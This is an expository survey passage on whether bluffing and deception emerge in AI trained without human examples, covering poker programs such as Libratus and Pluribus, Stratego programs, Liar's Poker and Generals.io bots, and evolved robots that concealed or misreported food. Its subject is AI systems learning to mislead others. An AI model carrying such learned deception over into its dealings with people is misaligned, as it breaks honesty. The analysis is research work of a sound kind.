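*Learning to Bluff* (Hurwitz and Marwala, 2007) reported bluffing by agents that learned in a more ordinary way. The agents played Lerpa, a game in which four players each hold three cards and decide in turn whether to play or fold. Those who play compete for three tricks, each worth a chip, and anyone who plays without taking a trick loses three chips. A player with a poor hand might therefore bluff by playing, in the hope that those who decide later will fold.

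Each agent had a small neural network, a program with many numbers that training adjusts. The network used the agent's cards and the other players' actions to predict the chances of winning zero, one, two or three tricks. After each decision, training moved the earlier prediction towards the later one, and at the end of the hand it moved the prediction towards the actual result. The agents usually chose the action with the best predicted return but occasionally tried another.

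The first agent that Hurwitz and Marwala trained lost chips early and soon started folding every hand. After about forty hands it played a few more, lost again, and folded from then on. An agent that always folds learns nothing more about how playing would turn out, so the researchers had to force it to play its first 200 hands. Counterfactual regret minimization doesn't have this problem, because it also evaluates the actions the player did not take.

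The evidence for bluffing is a single deal that four learning agents played over and over. One agent, named Randy, decided first and chose to play with a low trump and two other low cards. Roderick, which had a high trump and an ace in another suit, folded. The last agent, AIden, had two high trumps and won all three tricks. After many repetitions, Randy started folding, and Roderick immediately stopped folding. Hurwitz and Marwala conclude that Randy had been bluffing and that the bluff had worked.

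Roderick's change suggests that Randy's decision to play had been keeping Roderick out. But an extra opponent can make a hand less attractive even without giving a false impression of strength, because there is one more player to beat. The supposed bluff also lost Randy three chips each time, and learning removed it. A bluff learned for its effect on others should gain chips and survive further learning, so the paper is weak evidence that the agents learned to deceive.

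### Libratus

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the game, who shared a $200,000 prize pool. Libratus won an average of nearly $15 in play money per hand, or 0.147 of the big blind, a $100 bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. If the hands are treated as independent, luck alone would produce a result this good in roughly 2 out of 10,000 matches.

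Libratus had three parts. The first used counterfactual regret minimization before the match to compute a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together. The second re-solved the rest of a hand in much finer detail once play reached the later stages. The new solution had to fit the blueprint, because the right play with one set of cards depends on what the program would do with all the others. The third repaired the blueprint each night.

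Brown and Sandholm write that these techniques use neither human data nor expert knowledge of the game. People did have a small influence on the program. In its nightly repairs, Libratus computed replies to some of the first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most. Their bets helped select the situations it studied, but it worked out what to do in them by playing against itself. The bet sizes in the blueprint also roughly followed those of earlier poker programs. None of this is imitation, since Libratus never learned to act as the professionals did. Sandholm and Brown (2017) say in *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session, that it did not even look at the professionals' cards when they were revealed.

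*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, mistakenly describes Libratus as based on a neural network. The Libratus paper describes a stored regret value for each action, and the only neural network it mentions belongs to DeepStack, a rival program. The difference matters for judging whether Libratus contained anything like an intention to deceive, because a stored regret has a known meaning in chips, while researchers often struggle to say what the numbers inside a neural network represent.

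The size of Libratus's bets surprised the professionals most. Sandholm and Brown explain that people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot. Brown recalled the effect of these overbets (bets larger than the pot) in a 2023 interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, which Dharna and colleagues quote. When Libratus bet everything it had into a pot of $100 or $200, a professional with the second-best possible hand might sit for five minutes wondering whether it was a bluff.

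The arithmetic in the previous section shows why this was so hard. When a player bets twenty times the pot, up to 20 in 41 of those bets can be bluffs, or almost half, compared with one in three for a pot-sized bet. The opponent then has an almost even chance of being ahead, but should call only one time in 21. Brown said good players had avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players who went all-in for no reason. Overbetting works only if the bettor has the right balance of strong and weak hands.

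After each day's play, the researchers also gave the professionals a list of every hand Libratus had held. Normally a player sees an opponent's cards only when nobody folds, which Brown said happens in about a third of hands. The professionals could therefore see when Libratus had bluffed, but they still lost.

### Pluribus

With more than two players, counterfactual regret minimization no longer guarantees an equilibrium, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm tested whether the method would work anyway. Their program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit hold'em.

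Pluribus began by playing at random against five copies of itself, with no data from human players or earlier programs. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and worked out how the alternatives would have turned out. To save time, it skipped actions whose regret was already extremely negative in 95% of rounds. The blueprint strategy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server and cost about $144 in rented computing. Brown told Hernandez (2019), in *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually*, that the program sometimes bet with a weak hand and won because its opponent folded, which made it more likely to do the same again.

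After the first round of betting, Pluribus improved on the blueprint by searching a few moves ahead. It calculated how it would play every hand it could hold, then looked up the action for its actual cards. The search also allowed each player to switch to a different way of playing later in the hand, such as folding or calling more often. A one-sided plan, such as betting only with the best cards, scores badly in this search because opponents can adjust to it.

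In the main experiment, thirteen professionals took turns filling the other five seats over 12 days and 10,000 hands. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The uncertainty was large even though Brown and Sandholm had used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from the score. They estimated that a break-even program would have a 2.8% chance of doing this well. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

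Facebook later repeated the second experiment with Linus Loeliger, whom many regarded as the best player in the world at this form of poker. He lost by 0.005 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.010, so the match does not show that Pluribus was the better player.

Hernandez describes a bluff against Loeliger from the main experiment. Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs and raised to $250, and two players called. The first three shared cards were the jack of spades, the five of diamonds and the king of clubs, which gave Pluribus no pair. It bet $800, the size of the pot, and Loeliger called. The next card was the three of hearts. Pluribus bet the pot again, now $2,400, and Loeliger called again. The last card was the eight of spades. Pluribus still had no pair, but it bet its remaining $6,550 into a pot of $7,200. Loeliger folded a pair of kings, which would have won.

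If any hand that called would have beaten Pluribus's, that last bet had to succeed about 48% of the time to break even. Loeliger would have gained by calling if more than about 32% of such bets were bluffs. One hand cannot show how close Pluribus came to that rate, and the papers on Libratus and Pluribus report how much the programs won, not how often they bluffed. Darren Elias, one of the professionals who faced five copies of Pluribus, thought its main strength was mixing its actions. People try to do the same, he said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), but most can't do it perfectly randomly and consistently.

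Pluribus also made "donk bets" far more often than the professionals it beat. A donk bet opens a round after the player ended the previous one by calling, and the name reflects its reputation as a weak move that seldom makes sense. Early in self-play, Pluribus sometimes "limped", entering a hand by just matching the big blind, but it gradually stopped. Professionals also consider limping a mistake, except for the player who has already had to put in half the amount.

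These matches settled whether a program can bluff a professional, though research on poker programs continues, for example with *AlphaExploitem* (2026). Dharna and colleagues, writing in August 2026, treat games as an area in which AI systems have long been better than the best people. Poker programs now also influence how people play. Brown said that by 2023 professional players were all training with bots, and that overbets had become much more popular in high-stakes games.

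### What the records of play show

The best evidence that bluffing needs no human example is how these programs learned. Pluribus had no human games to copy, and Libratus used the professionals' bets only to choose what to study. The programs' huge overbets and donk bets are further evidence, because a program that imitated the professionals of the time would have learned to avoid them.

Self-play also provides some evidence that the bluffs persisted because of their effect on opponents. In the Kuhn example, betting the jack gains regret when an opponent with the queen folds and loses it when that opponent calls. Pluribus tested every action in a similar way and dropped limping but kept bluffing, although no theorem guaranteed that bluffing would persist in a six-player game. A more direct test would be to train the program against opponents who ignore its bets when making decisions, as Sahbane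 and colleagues did with their war game, and see whether the bluffs disappear.

"The AI doesn't see bluffing as deceptive," Brown told The Verge in 2019, according to Tangermann's *Facebook's "Superhuman" Poker AI Out-Bluffs World's Top Players*. He said it only picks the decision that will make the most money. Brown told Hernandez that people think of bluffing as a very human ability, a matter of looking into someone's eyes, but "it's really about math".

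This is a fair description of the self-play stage, where the program adds up chips, but it fits the search stage less well. Brown told Popular Science, for *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, that the AI "knows" its opponents would fold if it bet only with good hands. The wording is loose, but there is a real calculation behind it. During a hand, Pluribus tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current point with each possible pair of cards. These are roughly the probabilities that an opponent who knew its strategy would assign to its cards. The program therefore represents something close to what a well-informed opponent should believe, and it chooses a strategy that keeps this opponent uncertain. Whether that amounts to an intention depends on how intention is defined. The behavioural definition of deception adopted earlier does not require one, and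 a bluff that makes Loeliger fold the winning hand satisfies it.

These results don't show that self-play produces a general tendency to mislead. Bluffing is part of playing poker well, because the rules hide the cards and let players communicate only through their bets. A program that never bluffed would give its opponents information, and Sandholm and Brown list never bluffing as a "tell", a habit that gives a player away. Libratus and Pluribus could only play poker, so they could not have shown a tendency to mislead anywhere else.

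The bluffing also depends on the exact rules. In Kuhn's game, bluffing is no longer profitable once bets are large enough compared with the ante, and the same program would then learn not to bluff. The first player in the original game can do equally well without bluffing, but nothing in the program favours that honest strategy because it counts only chips.

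## Bluffing in Stratego, Liar's Poker and other games learned by self-play

Each player in the board game Stratego hides the ranks of 40 pieces, compared with two cards in hold'em. Both players secretly arrange their pieces on a ten-by-ten board, then take turns moving one. They can see where the enemy pieces stand but not their ranks. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn the two ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. If the ranks are equal, both pieces leave. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it beats the 10, the strongest piece, when it attacks. Each player's eight Scouts rank 2, just above the Spy.

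A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, while a Stratego army has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. A piece's moves give clues to its rank. For example, a piece that chases an enemy 8 is probably a 9 or a 10, so a player can gain by chasing with a weaker piece.

### DeepNash

DeepNash, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Stratego in 2022 by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The poker programs kept a running total for every action in every situation, and Stratego has far too many situations for that. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also circle around an equilibrium without settling, as in Kuhn's game. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, stopped the circling by adjusting the reward. A player's adjusted reward is

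*r* − η log(*p*/*p*₀) + η log(*q*/*q*₀),

where *r* is the game's own reward, *p* is the probability with which the player chose its action, and *p*₀ is the probability that a fixed reference strategy gives to that action. The letters *q* and *q*₀ stand for the same probabilities on the opponent's side, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Departing from the reference now costs something, and this makes the learning settle down. The strategy it settles on becomes the next reference, and the process repeats.

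Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In the first reference strategy, both players show heads 99.9% of the time. Learning settles with one player showing heads 90% of the time and the other 26%. Further rounds bring both towards 50%, the equilibrium. This convergence is proven for small two-player zero-sum games, but in Stratego the evidence for it is how well the program plays.

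In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games against people on a gaming website and won 42. Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from games on the site. In the first, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent led the Scout towards their Spy, tried to capture it with the Spy and lost the Spy. In the second, DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10, and the opponent took the move for a bluff with a weak piece, attacked with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, DeepNash moved an unrevealed Scout towards the opponent's 10 as though the Scout were the Spy, which helped DeepNash capture a 5 a few moves later.

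DeepNash also concealed information. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it assigned that move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another, it had lost a 7 and an 8 but had revealed none of its remaining pieces, while its opponent had revealed its 10, its 9, an 8 and two 7s. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

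The first bluff is the most convincing of the three. A Spy's attack on a moving piece makes sense only if that piece is the 10, so the attack shows that the opponent believed it was. The second is harder to interpret because an 8 beats every piece that can move except another 8, the 9 and the 10. Attacking an unknown piece with an 8 is often a good bet, even for a player who has inferred nothing from how that piece moved.

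The three examples don't show how often DeepNash bluffed or how often its bluffs worked. The researchers picked them to illustrate the program's abilities, and all three ended well for DeepNash. Eight of a player's 33 movable pieces are Scouts, so a program that ignored rank when choosing what to move would make about a quarter of its chases with Scouts. Some of those chases would lead an opponent into a mistake, and a reader looking through fifty games could probably find a few such cases.

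Researchers would get better evidence by counting every approach by an unrevealed weak piece, including those that failed, and comparing the total with that for strong pieces. They could then check whether opponents retreated more often than they would have if they had known the piece's rank, and whether the program won more games as a result. They could also adapt the control from Sahbane and colleagues' war game by training a second program with the ranks visible and checking whether its Scouts still chased 8s.

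### Ataraxos

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much stronger program, Ataraxos. It too learned from scratch, and training cost less than $8,000, compared with the paper's estimate of $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, although Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. DeepNash had easier opponents. According to Sokota and colleagues, by 2022 most players had left the website where it played, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program.

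The first of Ataraxos's three parts chooses moves with a neural network that learned from 163 million games of self-play. A smaller network learned alongside it to arrange the pieces. The designers give the move network a record of which pieces have threatened, fled from or declined to attack others. Both sides in self-play can therefore learn to guess a piece's rank from how it moves, which makes it worthwhile to move in misleading ways. Training penalises the network for straying from random play, heavily at first and then less and less. When the researchers relaxed this penalty too fast, the program improved quickly but its play became less varied, which often made it easy to exploit.

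The second part, the belief network, predicts each of the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. It learned to do this from self-play games.

The third part is a search before each move. Ataraxos draws a set of possible enemy armies from the belief network. For each move it could make, it plays out the next 40 moves against those armies, with the move network playing both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then shifts probability towards the moves that did better and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. If two moves start equally likely and one averages 0.022 higher on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), that move becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

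A bluff can score well in this search because the move network, when it plays the opponent's side, receives only the information an opponent would have. If it retreats from an approaching piece that might be the 10, the approach gains value even when the piece is a Scout. The move network's input also includes a rough estimate of what the opponent could work out about Ataraxos's own pieces, calculated as if all moves had been random. So Ataraxos, like Pluribus, has some information about what its opponent might believe. Sokota and colleagues do not test whether its bluffs depend on that information.

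Players said the Stratego program used some bluffs less than people do, and others that people consider far too risky. They also said its movements made its pieces unusually hard to identify. These impressions aren't backed by counts, but there is a figure for how it hides its Flag. About two-thirds of the time, it surrounds the Flag with Bombs, which only one kind of piece can remove, so an opponent can't rely on finding the Flag behind Bombs.

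Researchers could make the missing measurement by running the belief network from the opponent's side and recording the probability it assigns to a Scout being the 10, before and after the Scout chases an 8. If such chases regularly raised that probability and improved the program's results, they would meet the definition of a deceptive signal. Self-play could supply millions of games in which to count them.

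### The same method in a cooperative game

Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and they can give a limited number of hints about which of a partner's cards have a certain colour or number. With two players, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points over 10,000 games and reached 25 in 78% of them. With three players, it averaged 24.86 and reached 25 in 90% of games.

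Hanabi players don't know their own cards, so they could not score this well unless their partners' hints and plays were informative. As in Stratego, the program trained by self-play, guessed what was hidden and searched before acting, but in Hanabi it learned to inform the other players. Sokota and colleagues draw no conclusion about deception from the two games, but it is reasonable to infer that bluffing depends more on the payoffs than on this method of learning. An opponent's mistake in Stratego helps the program, while a partner's mistake in Hanabi lowers the score that all players share.

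The two games differ in much more than their payoffs, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Hanabi's rules also forbid false hints, so a player could only mislead a partner with a true one. Such a hint might lead the partner to play the right card while believing it to be a different one, so a high score does not show that no one was misled. Kuhn's poker isolates the effect of payoffs better, because changing only the size of the bet can make the best strategy stop bluffing.

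Sokota and colleagues also tested the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, in which two players cooperate against a third. All three see every card played, so a play that informs a partner also informs the opponent. Search helped the two-player side most, which the researchers attribute to better coordination. They report scores but do not say whether the partners learned to mislead the third player.

### Solly in Liar's Poker

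In Liar's Poker, players bid on how many times a digit appears across all hands, but each player sees only their own digits. The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone challenges, the bidder wins a unit from each opponent when the bid is true and pays each of them a unit when it is false. Before the count, a bidder challenged by everyone may make one higher bid, called a rebid.

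Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly on small versions of Liar's Poker, using DeepNash's learning method and no human games. In the main version, three players each hold three digits between 1 and 3. Suppose a player with no 3s bids "three 3s". The bid will be true about 32% of the time, because the other six digits may include at least three 3s. It still tends to mislead opponents into overestimating how many 3s the bidder has, because a player with two 3s, whose bid would be true 91% of the time, has much more reason to make it.

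Over 100 three-player hands against former Wall Street players with decades of experience, Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15. This average is too close to zero to show that Solly played better than they did. Solly rebid in about 33% of hands, compared with about 8% for each human.

Dewey and colleagues interpret the difference as more bluffing. They report a rate over all the hands played, which the Stratego papers do not, but a rebid is not necessarily a bluff. A player with a strong hand might bid low on one digit to see how the others react, then rebid on the digit they really hold. Another might rebid on a digit they lack, hoping to escape a losing bid. Telling these apart would require comparing each rebid with the player's hand, but Dewey and colleagues break down wins, but not rebids, by hand quality.

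Solly also played 1,000 two-player hands against each of two OpenAI language models from 2025, winning 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. Although the language models had learned from human text, which contains plenty of advice on bluffing, they mostly calculated the odds on the assumption that nobody was bluffing. Solly, which was trained without examples of human play, seems to have bluffed more than they did.

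### Generals.io

Generals.io is a real-time online war game played on a grid. Each player sees only their own territory and the squares next to it, and tries to capture the enemy's base, called the general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program from random settings, with a reward based only on winning or losing. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public site. It also beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

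The paper says that deception "emerges naturally" in Generals.io, for example when an attack on one side of the map distracts from the real attack elsewhere. This claim is part of its description of the game, and its experiments measured only wins, ratings and the effects of changes to the training. A scoreboard shows every player's total army and territory, so players can mislead opponents about where their armies are but not about their total size. A surprise attack may also succeed because the opponent can't see the army, without any false signal.

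Straka and colleagues looked for what the network had learned about hidden information and found a component whose activity tracks the likely position of the enemy general. After the two armies had met, but before the general came into view, this component peaked on the correct three-by-three block of squares in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This helps explain how the program attacks a target it cannot see, but does not show whether it tries to mislead the opponent about its own position. The researchers have released their code and replays of the program's games, so others could check how often it feints and whether defenders move the wrong way.

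## Evolved robots that hid or misreported the location of food

Researchers in Lausanne, Switzerland, evolved robots with a blue lamp that did nothing but give off light. A bet in poker or a move in Stratego counts towards winning whether or not it misleads anyone, but the robots' light had no meaning at first, so a robot could not use it to mislead others until they had begun to respond to it. The best-supported finding is that the robots evolved to hide information, although press reports said they had learned to lie.

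### The arena and the robots

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots at a time in a square arena three metres wide, with "food" near one corner and "poison" near the opposite one. Both glowed red and looked the same from a distance, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey at the food and black at the poison. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second on the grey paper and lost points at the same rate on the black. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others while it fed risked losing its place.

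Each robot had an all-round camera, a ring of blue light and a very small neural network. Two of the network's ten inputs registered food and poison underfoot, and faded to half strength about 0.7 seconds after the robot left the paper. The other eight measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Every input connected directly to three outputs, which set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the lamp. The lamp came on when

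*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀ > 0,

where each *x* is an input and each *w* is the strength of its connection to the lamp, between −1 and 1. The later studies added an eleventh input with a constant value, which raised the total number of connections from 30 to 33.

A robot's genome encoded the strengths of its connections as a string of bits. The first genomes were random, so the first robots had no information about how to move or what to look for. After each generation, the researchers picked 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents. They sometimes mixed the genomes of two parents, and flipped each bit in the copies with a probability of 1%. They repeated this for 500 generations, nearly all of it in a detailed physics simulation. Real robots behaved the same way as the simulated ones when the researchers loaded evolved genomes into them.

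The robots had no recorded behaviour to copy, and their score depended only on time spent at the food and the poison. Using the lamp did not directly raise or lower the score. However, the experimenters created the competition by leaving too little room at the food for all the robots.

### Clones and strangers

Floreano and colleagues formed each colony from either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. They selected as parents either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all the robots from the 20 best colonies. They evolved 20 separate populations under each of the four combinations, then repeated this with the lamps disabled.

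| Colony members | Basis for choosing parents | Where robots lit up | Colony score compared with disabled lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony score | Near food (12 populations) or near poison (8) | Higher |
| Clones | Individual score | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colony score | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individual score | Far from food | Lower |

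Evolutionary theory predicts the difference between clones and strangers. Imagine that a robot that lights its lamp at the food loses 100 points to crowding, while the others gain 300 points between them by finding the food sooner. If the robots are strangers, it has helped rival genomes at the expense of its own, but if they are clones, their shared genome gains 200 points overall. Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, generalises this. An act that helps others but harms the helper spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the benefit to the others and *c* is the loss to the helper. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that another Lausanne experiment, in which robots pushed tokens to a nest, confirmed the rule quantitatively.

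Selecting whole colonies has a similar effect even among unrelated robots, because a robot's genome is then copied only if its colony does well. Either relatedness or colony-level selection was enough for honest signals to evolve.

Robots can signal honestly by lighting up near either the food or the poison. When the researchers combined clones with selection by colony, robots moved towards blue light in all 12 populations that lit up near the food, and away from it in seven of the eight that lit up near the poison. Populations that signalled food scored about 30% higher, probably because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds. Even so, no population switched from one signal to the other in the last 200 generations. A change in the signal without a matching change in the response would have sent robots the wrong way.

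Signal and response did not match in this way among unrelated robots chosen by individual score. In all 20 populations they tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of them robots still moved towards blue light. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis based on these experiments, reports that these robots' colonies scored 4.7% lower than colonies with disabled lamps. Under the other three combinations, working lamps raised scores by between 7% and 17%. Each comparison is between colonies whose parents the researchers chose in the same way, which matters because scores differed among the four combinations even with the lamps disabled.

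Floreano and colleagues called this strategy deceptive and suggested how it had evolved. In the early generations, lamps came on at random. As robots got better at finding the food and staying there, most of the lit lamps were near it, so robots that followed blue light did better. A robot could then draw rivals away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. In a separate run where lamps could only flash at random, robots still came to follow them, which supports the first step. There was less evidence for the second step. Attraction to blue light declined over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if following it had become less useful, but the researchers did not report whether a robot scored more by lighting up away from the food.

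### Random lamps and evolved lamps

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots selected by individual score. In one experiment, each robot's lamp was lit at random half the time, regardless of the robot's genome. From the third generation on, blue light was stronger near the food than elsewhere because robots gathered there. After nine generations, the robots were following the light. Biologists call such accidental information a cue, and reserve "signal" for behaviour that evolved because of its effect on others.

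To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue light at each moment before it reached the food. They then calculated how often the food lay in each. If those shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the information index is

*I* = 1 − *H*/ln 4, where *H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄).

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same rank.

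In a second experiment, the robots' use of their lamps could evolve. At first robots still lit up about half the time everywhere, and the index rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. The index would have the same value if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other quarters 16% of the time. By then, the light was causing crowding around feeding robots. Robots evolved to use their lamps less, especially near the food, and the index fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52 they were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food.

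However, the index did not fall to zero, and robots still followed blue light. Their average attraction after generation 36 was 0.06 on a scale from −1 (always moving away) to 1 (always moving closer), compared with 0.2 when lamps flashed at random.

Even if robots rarely light their lamps at the food, blue light can still guide others to it when most of the robots are there. If eight robots are feeding with their lamps on 12% of the time, and two others are wandering with theirs on half the time, then on average about one lamp is lit at the food and one in the rest of the arena. Because the rest of the arena is about forty times as large, the light is much more concentrated at the food.

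### Why the robots never went completely dark

Mitri and colleagues argue that the robots did not all evolve to stay dark near the food because hiding became less valuable as it became more common. When most robots follow blue light, one that lights up while feeding soon attracts others and may lose its place. As more robots go dark near the food, the light becomes a less reliable sign of food, so fewer robots follow it strongly. Lighting up there then does a robot little harm, and selection hardly removes the robots that still do it.

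Mutation keeps producing careless signallers. In the 33-connection network, 88 bits control the lamp. Each has a 1% chance of flipping, so nearly three in five new robots have at least one of these bits changed, though many of the changes make little difference. The population stabilises when selection removes careless signallers about as fast as mutation creates them.

Mitri and colleagues tested this account in two ways, with mixed results. They measured selection against lighting up near the food by checking whether robots that did it less scored higher. This selection was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, as predicted, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. They also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its normal value halfway through the experiment. Lighting near the food fell by a third, which supports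 the idea that mutation maintains it. But the index stayed about the same because the robots had also become better at finding the food, so more of them were there and together they still revealed its location.

Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. Most never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so for more than half their time there. About a third of robots moved away from blue light, while another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

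### Five levels of relatedness

The 2007 study compared only clones and complete strangers. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), Mitri, Floreano and Keller added three intermediate levels of relatedness. They used groups of eight robots, with room for six at the food, and always chose parents by individual score. Relatedness here is the chance that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. In a group of seven clones and one stranger, the sender is one of the clones with probability 7/8, and six of the seven possible receivers then share its genome, so relatedness is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

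The researchers evolved 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1). They measured the reliability of the light with the 2009 index, but left out moments when a robot could see no blue light. Reliability rose with relatedness, with a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation between populations. Scores also rose with relatedness up to 0.75, but full clones did not score significantly higher than that.

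In a control experiment, the robots could not see blue light, so their use of the lamps could still evolve but could not affect what any robot did. The relationship between relatedness and score almost disappeared, with a correlation of 0.12 that could easily have been chance. This indicates that the light, rather than some other benefit of living among clones, produced most of the difference.

The same control provides the best evidence that unrelated robots hid the food because of the effect on others. Their light was less reliable than that of unrelated robots whose companions could not see it. In the blind groups, the light from crowds at the food revealed its location, but no robot could use that information, so there was no selection against it. When robots could see the light, selection removed some of the information. Similarly, when Sahbane and colleagues cut the link between a signaller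 and its opponent in their war game, the false signals disappeared.

The experiment also shows why counting signals can mislead. Populations of clones that used their lamps more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.88), while populations of strangers that did so tended to score lower (−0.49). Relatedness did not significantly affect how often robots lit their lamps, but more related robots lit them more near the food and less everywhere else.

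Later experiments support the role of relatedness, though few of them concern deception. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots worked with either a clone or a random partner, and helping became common only between clones. Unrelated robots helped less often than they would have by chance if they couldn't see their partner, so they were actively avoiding helping. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* found a similar pattern in bacteria that coordinate through chemical signals. The activity of a gene involved in making the signal fell as relatedness fell.

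Relatedness and selection by colony do not guarantee that robots communicate. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots with identical genomes and a shared score. When the robots had a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using their signal, so it could not mislead them either. Without the compass, three runs in a small arena produced three solutions that worked about equally well: a signal that referred to the food, a beacon that was always on, and no use of the signal.

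A conflict of interest does not always produce deception. In the simulations in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, populations ended up with honest signals, cheating or no signals, depending on the payoffs and the strategies present at the start. The study did not test relatedness, so it is not a repeat of the Lausanne experiments.

### Hiding and lying

MIT Technology Review covered the first study in *Robots evolve to deceive* (2007). Discover magazine ran an article by Abrams under a stronger headline, *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*. Abrams wrote that "cheater" robots told the others that the poison was food, and that heroic robots died to save their companions. Floreano and colleagues reported only that unrelated robots tended to light up far from the food. No robot died in their experiment, because robots only lost points for poison.

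Coverage of the 2009 study was similar. *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) described the experiment carefully, including the way selection weakened, but still called the result deception. Popular Science (2009) reported that the robots had "learned to lie" and that the researchers had programmed the first generation to turn on the light at the food. In fact, the first robots flashed at random. The mistake matters for the question of where deception comes from because it implies that the robots abandoned an honest signal designed by people. The article also claimed that a third of the robots had evolved to look for liars by avoiding the light. Mitri and colleagues gave the simpler explanation that selection had become too weak to remove the variation.

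A robot conceals information if it turns off its lamp at the food, and sends a false signal if it lights up where there is no food, provided that blue light usually means food and others follow it. The same robots could do both. Floreano and colleagues emphasised the false signal in 2007, while the 2009 paper emphasised concealment in unrelated robots evolved under nearly the same conditions. In the thesis, Mitri says that the earlier result only "looks like" a deceptive system and concludes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other".

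The information index doesn't show which description is right, because it measures how predictably blue light relates to food, whatever the direction. An index of 0.12 could also mean that the food lay in the dimmest quarter 52% of the time. But if blue light had usually led away from the food, robots that avoided it would have scored more and left more copies. The average robot was still slightly attracted to blue light, which suggests that the light weakly indicated where the food was.

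The 4.7% drop in colony scores is harder to explain, because robots that merely hid the food should have left the others no worse off than if the lamps had been disabled. Mitri's glossary uses this comparison to define a deceptive signal as one that evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that do not receive it. An unreliable signal leaves receivers worse off only in comparison with individuals that receive an accidental cue.

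Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots that responded to blue light in an extreme way. These robots scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for robots with the best response. Their extreme responses may be the result of chance mutations. In a colony with disabled lamps, the same mutations would do no harm, because there would be no blue light to approach or avoid.

However, these robots can account for only part of the loss. If 2.3% of robots each score 0.28 less, the average falls by about 0.006, or roughly 2%. The rest could come from small losses among the other robots, or from robots that followed lights to empty ground.

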